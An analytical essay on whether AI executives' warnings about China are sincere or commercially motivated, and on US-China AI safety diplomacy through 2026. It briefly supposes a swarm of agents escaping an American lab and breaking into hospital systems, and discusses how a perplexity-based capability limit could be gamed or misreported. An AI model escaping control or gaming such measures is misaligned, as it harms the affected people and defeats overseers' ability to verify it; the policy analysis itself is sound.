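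The Fifth Generation is a warning about trusting experts who want money, but claims about Chinese AI are much easier to check. In 1983 Congress was hearing about machines that nobody had built, whereas anyone with enough computers can now download Kimi K3 and test it. Outsiders can't test the rest of the argument, which is about what Beijing intends and what a lead of a few months would let a country do. On those questions Congress depends on experts who have a stake in the outcome about as much as it did in 1983.

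American chipmakers were also able to recover after falling behind. They gave up on memory, switched to more profitable products, and were ahead again within a decade. If Amodei is right that AI will help to build better AI, a country that falls behind might not be able to catch up. People who cite the 1980s as evidence that such fears pass are assuming that he is wrong about this.

The 1986 agreement is also relevant to slowing AI down. Two governments managed for a while to restrain an industry whose companies were competing hard. To do it, they needed detailed figures from every company and a threat that everyone believed. The restraint raised prices and made the established producers rich, and their customers eventually got rid of it. An agreement to pace AI development could run into all of these problems, though the higher prices would at least be in exchange for safety.

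The biggest difference between the AI labs and these earlier industries is in what they say about their own product. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. No chipmaker told Congress that memory chips threatened human survival, and Zuckerberg's notes did not describe Facebook as too dangerous for anyone to run. In the earlier cases a mistaken alarm cost money, about a billion dollars in each of the two where anyone has counted. If the lab leaders are right about the danger, hurrying to beat a rival that isn't really racing, or ignoring one that is, could do far more harm.

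## Conviction or commercial interest

Robert Cooper, the DARPA director who warned Congress about Japan in the 1980s, later admitted that he had used the threat to get funding. No AI executive has publicly said anything similar about China, so outsiders have to judge the executives' sincerity by their actions.

If lab leaders make the argument out of conviction, they should have warned about China before it was useful to do so, should keep to their position when it costs them money, and should apply the same principles to authoritarian governments that want to invest in their companies. If they make it out of commercial interest, a company's position should follow from what it sells, change when its business changes, and vary with the audience.

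Someone who believes closed models are safer will probably start a company that sells them, and his beliefs will then match his financial interests. Such a match is therefore only weak evidence of insincerity. A company may also accept a small loss to make a larger gain, so a sacrifice is good evidence of conviction only if the company had little prospect of getting the money back.

### What the companies sell and what they ask for

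In March 2025, the companies all answered the Trump administration's request for advice on AI policy, which makes them easy to compare. Just Security found concern about China's progress in nearly every submission. But Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, observed that the biggest companies didn't all want the same things. Most of the differences followed from their businesses.

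OpenAI used China to argue that it should be free to train on copyrighted work. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked for "balanced" export controls and complained that President Biden's three-tier system put disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers, of which Google is one. It also wanted a federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Google even cited China in arguing that companies should be able to challenge patents that officials had granted by mistake, noting that the number of American patents held by Chinese owners had grown by more than 30 per cent in a year.

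Meta told the White House that open models were "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer points out that Meta didn't mention the Chinese military researchers who had built a tool from Llama.

Anthropic also cited DeepSeek, reporting that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the wording was clearly malicious. It concluded that the government needed to be able to test new models quickly. Platformer's author, who discloses that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, argued that the company was presenting a safety policy as a national security one to make it more acceptable. Anthropic used the word "safety" only in the name of a government institute, OpenAI and Google each used it once, and Meta never did. All four were writing for an administration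 whose vice president had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", so some of their emphasis on China reflects what they thought the administration wanted to hear.

In October 2025, OpenAI pointed to China to argue that the United States needed more electricity. It told the White House that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51 (OpenAI, 2025).

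| Company | Revenue interest | What it wants done about China | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Sells AI chips worldwide | Sell American chips widely, including competitive ones to China | Yes |
| Anthropic | Sells access to closed models, and competes with cheap Chinese ones | Keep chips and model outputs from Chinese labs, and test all powerful models | Mostly, but it gives up Chinese customers and would have to pass the tests itself |
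| OpenAI | Sells access to closed models, and needs huge data centres | Build power plants and data centres, allow training on copyrighted work, and override state laws | Yes |
| Google | Sells advertising, cloud computing and AI | Write export controls that spare cloud providers, and override state laws | Yes |
| Meta | Sells advertising, and gives some models away | Leave American open models unrestricted | Yes |

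Meta's position also changed with its business. Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence shortly before Meta turned to models it could charge for, but a year later, when AI was far more capable, he was promoting openness again. If danger had been his main reason for caution, he should have grown more cautious as the models improved.

The journalist Robert Wright had long suspected that some AI companies exaggerated the Chinese threat to get subsidies and avoid regulation. In *Sam Altman Indicted by ChatGPT*, Wright (2025) gave ChatGPT the submissions from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and asked it to rank the companies by how much they stressed beating China, and then by how much they asked for government support or loose regulation. OpenAI came first on both lists. That is suggestive, but with only three companies, the same company would come first in two random rankings a third of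 the time. Wright acknowledges that the second places seemed to count against his theory, but he thinks they fit his earlier view that Amodei's hawkishness is more genuinely ideological than Altman's.

### Huang and Amodei on selling chips

Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei both want America to stay ahead of China but draw opposite conclusions about chips. Huang, Nvidia's chief, told the Senate Banking Committee in written testimony on 3 December that America "must win the global AI competition" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He listed three principles: the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and open models are important to the country's freedom to innovate.

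Huang counts China as part of the world that should use American technology. According to The Next Web, he has consistently argued that limits on Nvidia's sales there hurt American competitiveness without slowing Chinese AI. In December 2025 he told reporters that America should "offer the most competitive chips we can to the Chinese market". Nvidia would earn more if Washington agreed. Anthropic would benefit from export controls, which slow some of its competitors and don't cost it any chip sales.

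Each man favours the policy that would help his own company. At least one of them must be wrong about what the controls do, and the evidence is mostly against Huang. Liang Wenfeng has blamed the chip bans for DeepSeek's difficulties, and Chinese companies have gone to great trouble to rent or smuggle restricted chips, which they would have had little reason to do if the controls made no difference. Huang could still be right that the controls will eventually help Huawei replace Nvidia.

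His second principle is a better test of his sincerity, because Congress has considered a similar requirement. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. In a statement published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lobbying to kill it. If Warren is right, Huang opposed making the principle binding on his own company, though he could believe in it and still think the law unnecessary.

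The hearing was about smuggling. In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Warren says the main question is how Huang spent years boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk". Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China. His statement doesn't show how carefully Nvidia checked its customers. A chipmaker earns the same from a sale wherever the chip ends up, so it has less reason than the government to investigate buyers. Huang said Nvidia was now investing in preventing smuggling, with a new chief compliance officer and software to help detect it.

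### The revenue Anthropic gave up and the money it took

Anthropic's strongest claim to sincerity is that it turned away customers. Amodei writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company gave up "several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, and Amodei doesn't say what period it covers.

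Even a few hundred million dollars is a sacrifice, but Anthropic could hope to recover some of it. The September 2025 ownership rule made it harder for Chinese labs to copy Claude and could reassure American officials who were deciding which AI to buy. The timing of Amodei's views is better evidence of conviction, because he proposed denying chips to authoritarian rivals in October 2024, three months before R1 made investors take Chinese competition seriously.

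Amodei was less strict about Gulf money. In July 2025 he told Anthropic's staff in a message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, although this would "enrich dictators". The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the message, which Wired had obtained. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that without it Anthropic would find it substantially harder to stay at the frontier. He added that never letting a bad person benefit from the company's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

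Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, reports that Anthropic refused Saudi money in 2024 on national security grounds. By 2025, Amodei wanted "narrowly scoped", "purely financial" investment that wouldn't give Gulf governments influence over the company. Qatar's state investment fund invested in September 2025, the same month Anthropic barred Chinese-owned customers. According to Zawya, the fund invested again in the next two rounds, the latest of which valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

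Anthropic can defend treating Qatar differently from China. Qatar has no frontier labs that could copy Claude, and a small shareholder can't give a company orders. Amodei's main fear about Gulf states is that they might seize large data centres on their own territory, which they can't do by buying shares. But in 2024 he wrote about authoritarian governments in general, and the message to staff shows that he knew he was compromising. He was willing to forgo hundreds of millions of dollars over China, but not access to a pool of money at least a hundred times larger.

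Amodei's reason for compromising was that Anthropic needed the capital to stay at the frontier. If he thinks the world is safer with a careful company among the leaders, raising the money serves both his convictions and his shareholders. But the same reasoning could justify almost anything profitable, so outsiders can't use it to tell conviction from commercial interest.

Other AI companies have taken Gulf money. Fortune (2026) reports that Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's state fund, invested $3 billion in Musk's xAI shortly before xAI merged with SpaceX, and that state investors from Qatar, Oman and Abu Dhabi had also bought stakes. OpenAI is building Stargate UAE. Amodei's message is more revealing than these deals mainly because he described the conflict with his principles in writing, to people who might object.

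### The dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Defense Department told AI contractors that they must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Officials were already using Anthropic's Claude on classified networks for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

In his statement of 26 February, Amodei says the Department of War threatened to drop Anthropic, to label it a "supply chain risk", and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats contradict each other, because one implies that Claude endangers national security and the other that Claude is essential to it. On 4 March the department sent a letter confirming the label. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) says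 that the company would go to court, and that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department.

The department's threats had made the consequences of refusing clear in advance. A company that talked about democracy only to win favour in Washington would probably have given way. Amodei had also published his objections to domestic surveillance a month earlier, when he ranked democracies second among the governments that might abuse AI. The dispute is good evidence that he means what he says about limiting democratic governments. It is only indirect evidence that he is sincere about China, since he could oppose surveillance at home and still exaggerate the danger from Beijing.

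His refusal was also narrower than it sounded, because he didn't reject autonomous weapons in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense" once the technology was reliable enough. He also opened the statement by declaring his belief in using AI to defeat "our autocratic adversaries", and cited the lost Chinese revenue as proof. His hostility to China helped defend him against the charge of disloyalty.

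OpenAI took over the Pentagon work. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, the New Yorker writer Andrew Marantz says Altman publicly supported Anthropic's limits while privately negotiating for the same contract. Amodei called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" in a staff memo that leaked in March, and later apologised for the memo's tone (Fortune, 2026). Altman said it was "bad for society" when companies abandoned democratic norms. He seems to have meant that a private company shouldn't overrule an elected government, while Amodei thinks democracy also requires limits on what an elected government can do. Each man used a meaning of "democratic" that supported his own company's decision.

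### Altman's warnings in 2017

In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Marantz and Ronan Farrow. According to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan*, the investigation reports that from 2017 Altman repeatedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. When officials asked how he knew, he answered, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch".

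*Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) also relays the New Yorker's account and says intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* says Altman disputes or doesn't recall several events in the investigation, but it doesn't say whether this is one of them.

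If the account is accurate, Altman was warning about China seven years before his article on democratic AI. But he attached the warning to a request for money and apparently never supported it with evidence, so it is a weaker sign of conviction than an early warning would normally be. He may have believed a rumour, but telling intelligence officials that a foreign project exists is a much stronger claim than saying that one might.

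Landymore also describes a "countries plan" from the same year. Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, reportedly considered playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war for the company's technology. According to Page Hedley, OpenAI's ethics adviser, the premise was "what if we sold it to Putin?", and the leaders didn't dispute that. The leaders dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit. OpenAI says it was one of many ideas it considered, and Marantz says the company defended itself partly by saying it had talked about giving the technology away rather than selling it. People who thought authoritarian AI was the greatest danger would hardly have considered doing either. OpenAI's commitment to keeping AI in democratic hands therefore probably came later.

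Marantz says Altman presented China as the adversary when discussing national security and Google when discussing business. Farrow describes him as someone who works out what the other person wants and says he wants it too. Altman's public record partly fits that description. He called for global cooperation when speaking to a Beijing audience in 2023, and for a coalition against authoritarian states a year later in Washington. Marantz adds that Biden administration officials remember him urging them to regulate AI more heavily, while under President Trump he has opposed mandatory vetting. Altman says he has adapted to changing circumstances. But his positions have changed at convenient times, and the commercial explanation fits him better than it fits Amodei.

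### Political spending and share sales

Political spending alone is weak evidence of motive, since people lobby out of both conviction and self-interest. Guancha's *不能让中国追上”，美国AI巨头越来越鹰* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Guardian article, reports that Anthropic has spent millions of dollars lobbying for stronger regulation, in addition to the $40 million it gave to a nonprofit campaigning for safety rules. Brockman gave $25 million to a group supporting Trump, and Amodei told his staff in the leaked memo that Anthropic's failure to donate was one of the real reasons the administration disliked it, according to CTV News. Warren says that Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club that cost $1 million a head.

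The policies the money is meant to promote are more informative. Huang wants fewer limits on his sales, and the network that Brockman funds wants lighter regulation of companies like his. Anthropic is paying to promote rules that it would have to follow itself. Critics reply that a rich company can afford safety tests more easily than a start-up can, so the rules might protect Anthropic from competition. That is possible, but the tests Amodei proposes would cover only the most powerful models, which no ordinary start-up can afford to train.

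The companies' plans to sell shares to the public give their leaders another reason to talk about national security. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market debuts that could value them at many hundreds of billions of dollars. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) cites Liu Shaoshan, a Chinese AI researcher who used to work with Amodei. Liu told the newspaper that once people believe AI will decide national security, they see an AI company as "strategic infrastructure", and that this raises its valuation.

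Liu's argument weakens the case that Anthropic's lost revenue shows conviction. Investors pay many times a growing company's yearly revenue, so giving up several hundred million dollars a year could reduce Anthropic's value by billions. But 1 per cent of its $965 billion valuation is nearly $10 billion, so the company could make up for the loss if investors valued it even slightly more for its perceived strategic importance. Nobody has shown that warnings about China raised the valuation, and investors may have been responding to Claude's strong sales.

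### The case against Amodei and his defence

Criticism of Amodei grew louder in September 2026, when he called for pacing and for tighter restrictions on China in the same essay. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, published by the newsletter Hard Reset, Shultz (2026) accuses him of begging for an AI cold war. Shultz argues that a company founder shouldn't be making foreign policy, that Amodei offers no evidence that Chinese developers ignore alignment, and that the United States is the only country currently relying on AI for military dominance. But Shultz praises Amodei for wanting independent evaluators inside the labs and for getting rival executives to talk to one another.

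Shultz's most specific charge is that distillation is "a commercial concern" that Amodei has presented as a security threat. In the Global Times, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues more broadly that cheap Chinese open models are challenging Anthropic's business, so Amodei wants to cut Chinese companies off from American technology to protect his advantage. The Chinese state owns the Global Times and has its own interest in discrediting chip controls, but American investors have said similar things. The newspaper quotes Chamath Palihapitiya, who wrote that Amodei was making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

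Distillation can be both a commercial and a security problem. If a Chinese lab copies Claude's hacking skills, Anthropic loses customers and the Chinese government may gain a weapon. In his essay, Amodei asked for a crackdown on distillation by companies in authoritarian countries. A purely commercial complaint would also cover American and European companies that copy Claude, although Anthropic can more easily sue those.

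In July, when the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, Amodei argued that it would not make anyone safer. This is the best reply to Xiao and Palihapitiya, because the ban would have removed Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market. If he were using China mainly to get rid of competitors, supporting the ban would have been his best opportunity. He does want the government to test open models before release, which could block some of them, but he wants the same tests for Anthropic's models.

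Quartz says Amodei's argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* may be sincere, but calls its timing "marketing-grade" because Anthropic released an update to Claude the same day. AI companies update their products so often that this coincidence means little. Quartz makes a stronger point when it notes that Amodei describes the trillions of dollars at stake as a trap while his own company earns revenue from AI.

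The Guardian article that Guancha summarises finds both economic self-interest and deep-rooted hawkishness in the industry, and the two can easily reinforce each other. Investors prefer to fund founders whose beliefs suit a profitable business. As the company grows, its leaders constantly hear from colleagues and customers who share those beliefs, and they have strong incentives to find the supporting evidence convincing. Their financial interests can therefore affect what they say even when they are sincere. Motives can also differ within a company, where the chief executive may worry about a Chinese army while the sales staff worry about a cheaper Chinese model.

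### When a self-serving argument is sound

An argument can be right even if the person making it profits from it. The American chipmakers of the 1980s were right about their Japanese competitors, even though the remedy worked badly. Anyone assessing a lab leader's argument should therefore check the threat and the remedy separately.

OpenAI says China added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024. Anyone can check that figure, and OpenAI's need for power doesn't make it less accurate. But the figure doesn't show that American AI needs public money for power plants, or that the families living near them should pay higher bills. OpenAI would have to argue for both conclusions separately, and it would benefit most if nobody asked it to.

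A speaker's motives matter more when outsiders can't check the claim. This was true of Altman's 2017 claim about a secret Chinese project, as it is of most statements today about the Chinese government's intentions. In such cases listeners have to rely partly on the speaker's honesty, and should give less weight to someone who will make money if they believe him.

An admission deserves more weight when it hurts the person making it. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He gained nothing commercially by saying so, and he strengthened the case for controls that would reduce Nvidia's sales. His statement is therefore stronger evidence that smuggling happens than Amodei's, because Amodei has been using smuggling as an argument for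 tighter controls all along.

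## Whether the rhetoric crowds out cooperation on safety

Even a sincere warning about China can add to the risks that Amodei and Altman say they want to reduce if it makes the US and Chinese governments less willing to cooperate on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the struggle over AI partly to a belief, common among American policymakers and think tanks, that whoever first builds something like AGI wins. People who believe that have little reason to accept limits on their own side.

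Talk of democracies against China could crowd out cooperation in three ways:

- It could make American officials fear that any restraint helps China, so they refuse safety measures they would otherwise accept.
- It could make Chinese officials read American safety proposals as *containment*, meaning an attempt to hold China back.
- It could remove advocates for talks, because people who might have pressed for them fear looking disloyal or come to think that talking is pointless.

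The effects of the rhetoric are hard to separate from those of policy. Beijing reacts to export controls as well as to lab leaders' essays, and it would object to the controls even without the rhetoric.

### From Bletchley to Beijing

Britain held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China and the United States signed its declaration, which warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed to test models before release.

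Later that month President Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed to start government talks on AI. Officials held one round, in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. But in Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise was easy to make because the United States had already adopted the same rule on its own in 2022, and neither country had to give up a weapon or a model.

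Cooperation weakened after Trump returned to office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned other governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes. Britain also refused, but complained that the statement didn't sufficiently address national security and global governance. In his own statement, Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had neglected security risks, and also said that democracies must lead.

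That July the White House published its AI Action Plan. The Arms Control Association, in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, quotes the plan as saying America was "in a race to achieve global dominance", and explains that the administration expected to win it with a hands-off policy. Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. The White House had no interest in such a body, and in September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that America rejected any centralised international control of AI.

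China presented its organisation as open to everyone, but basing it in Shanghai would also give Beijing influence in countries where Chinese companies want to sell AI. Both governments were recruiting partner countries, though only China described this as cooperation. Asia Times reports that by July 2026 China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the global South.

Official talks resumed in 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes Trump's trip to Beijing that May as the first visit by an American president in nine years. Trump and Xi agreed there to launch a government dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence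 talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the first talks would take place before Xi's visit to Washington.

Fudan University also cites reports that both governments had put their trade negotiators in charge of AI, whereas in the 2024 round they had treated it as a matter for diplomacy and science. Trade negotiators meet often, which helps keep a dialogue going. But they also bargain over export controls, so a dispute over chips could easily delay work on safety.

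### The labs ask to slow down

The strongest pressure for something more than dialogue came from within the AI companies. By 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), as Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The petition asks the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, but it doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it names no rival. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

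On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which asks for an actual slowdown. Amodei says this doesn't mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.
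2. *Coordination among democracies.* Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that everyone complies.

Amodei kept the rest of his China policy. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and reports that he wanted to keep the chip controls and bring China under similar limits on the pace of AI.

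The essay also reversed Amodei's earlier position. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, points out that as late as January he had ruled out a slowdown because autocracies wouldn't join it. This is the best evidence that the China argument can deter calls for restraint, since it had persuaded one of the most influential people in the industry not to make one. But he then called for a slowdown without thinking any better of the Chinese government, so the argument deterred him only temporarily.

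The rhetoric did not silence other lab leaders either. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for international institutions long before that. In 2025 he suggested a "CERN for AGI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries share, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to watch for unsafe projects. By September 2026 cooperation had plenty of advocates in the American labs, but they had no government willing to listen.

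### Trump's reasons for refusing

Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. He told journalists that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then posted that the only guardrail America needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (*Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*, 2026).

On 26 September, just after Xi's visit, Trump said that people who wanted to put the brakes on AI were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". He didn't want to work with China on the technology either, saying "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). Three days later he repeated that governing AI with Xi would make it harder for American companies to build better products than Chinese ones. KSL's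 *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* also quotes the Republican House Speaker, Mike Johnson, who warned that with too much regulation "we'll lose the race to China".

Trump and Johnson both argued that restraint would help China, as the crowding-out claim predicts. But an official's stated reason may not be the decisive one. Trump also called the fear that AI threatens humanity a hoax and compared it to global warming. Someone who doesn't believe in a danger won't slow down to avoid it, whoever the rival is. The China argument is to blame only if Trump would have accepted a slowdown had China been far behind or friendly, and he refused one even though he said China was far behind.

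Trump's remarks are also some evidence against Amodei's expectation that a lead will make an agreement easier, because Trump thought the lead was a reason not to make an agreement.

Trump would have had public support for a more cautious approach. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that KSL cites, 55 per cent of Americans said it would be good to slow AI development, and 73 per cent worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, describes Trump and his allies as isolated in insisting on acceleration without rules, and contrasts his position even with Xi's.

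If lab leaders taught officials in Washington to fear losing to China, they could not remove that fear when they later wanted to. In 2025 Amodei agreed that slowing down would let China get ahead, and in September 2026 Trump and Johnson used that argument against him.

### What the September summit produced

Before Xi arrived, Altman tried to appeal to the two presidents' vanity by telling Fortune that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize if they struck a deal on AI safety. CNBC reported that Altman would attend the state dinner for Xi. Shultz was relieved that the guest would be Altman and not Amodei, who had just told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Amodei's language may well have made him a less suitable go-between, though Trump's allies also had domestic reasons to dislike him.

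The presidents did not agree to slow anything down. The White House announced a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and planned to hold their next high-level exchange on AI's risks and benefits no later than November. They also planned to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

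A hotline of this kind would help in an accident such as a swarm of agents escaping from an American lab and breaking into Chinese hospitals' computers. Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. Over the hotline, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and share information that would help to stop the agents, though Beijing would still have to believe them. The hotline wouldn't make the escape less likely, and it doesn't require either country to train its models more slowly.

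That makes it a weak test of the crowding-out claim, which is most plausible for agreements that would slow a country down. Neither president had to agree to slow down. Trump was able to accept the channel and, a day later, reject working with China on AI.

### How Beijing heard the proposal

At the summit Xi said that AI must develop under human control. But Chinese officials had not welcomed Amodei's essay. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI.

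According to Global Times, Guo was answering a journalist's question about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage in AI would endanger American security. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* presents his words more broadly, as a verdict on the whole American debate about AI safety. On Global Times's account, Guo was objecting to the rhetoric about China rather than to an AI slowdown. His reply is the most direct evidence that democratic-bloc rhetoric makes safety proposals harder for Beijing to accept, because an official complained about the rhetoric itself.

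Beijing might not have agreed to the proposal even if the essay had been more polite. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told Global Times that the demands revealed a "desire to preserve US AI advantage". Liang could have reached that conclusion from the export controls alone. Other analysts in the article thought that the labs wanted safety rules to keep out smaller competitors, and the newspaper noted that Anthropic was still buying enormous amounts of computing power. It also quoted David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who had called the proposal "regulatory capture". An American nationalist and a Chinese state newspaper made the same accusation, so distrust of the labs' motives didn't depend on hearing China described as an enemy.

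Chinese analysts read what American executives write. Fudan University summarised Amodei's June 2026 essay for its readers, including his plan for a coalition of democracies, so his warnings reach people who advise on Chinese policy even when he is writing for Americans. But some Chinese commentators are suspicious of any American overture. According to Asia Times, they said before the summit that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls further.

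### A voluntary accord and two proposals

On 29 September, Trump again ruled out working with Xi and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with Greg Brockman for OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord, companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, pay an independent outsider to check it again, and have a board committee oversee all of this.

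The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. None of its four layers limits how fast a company may advance or involves another country. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei told reporters it was "a start", while Sacks treated the work as complete.

Trump was evidently willing to support safety measures that didn't slow American companies down. In June he had also signed an order asking developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review before release. This fits the idea that fear of China sets the limit on what Washington will accept, but an ordinary dislike of regulation would explain it equally well.

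The second part of Amodei's essay, published in November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He also restated his third step, this time naming China instead of authoritarian governments in general. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

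Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei also supports three bills on chips meant to preserve the lead that makes such precautions feasible.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want labs to agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab could pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

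Such limits need a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of four, and better models have lower perplexity. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

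An agreed number would be especially valuable in a deal with China, because each side could in principle report it without handing over a model's weights. Kaplan's objections would also be more serious in such a deal. A lab that wanted to cheat could report the score of an older model, or train a new one in ways that made it more dangerous without changing its perplexity. American labs could send evaluators to check one another, but China and the United States would first have to agree on who the evaluators were.

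### Other obstacles to an agreement

Verification would be difficult even without the hostile rhetoric. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is training or how much a lab's methods have improved. To check this, inspectors would need something like the access Amodei wants for embedded evaluators. Washington would have to let people Beijing trusts into labs it is trying to protect from Chinese spies, and Beijing would have to give Americans the same access.

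The Cold War suggests that verification can matter more than tone. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983, and in 1987 he signed a treaty with it that abolished a class of nuclear missiles and let each side inspect the other. His harsh words did not rule out an agreement, though they may have delayed it, since relations had improved a good deal by then.

The two governments also distrust each other for reasons unrelated to essays about AI, including Taiwan, trade and cyberattacks. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observes that each country sees the other as the problem. China also has a clear interest in refusing to slow down while it is behind.

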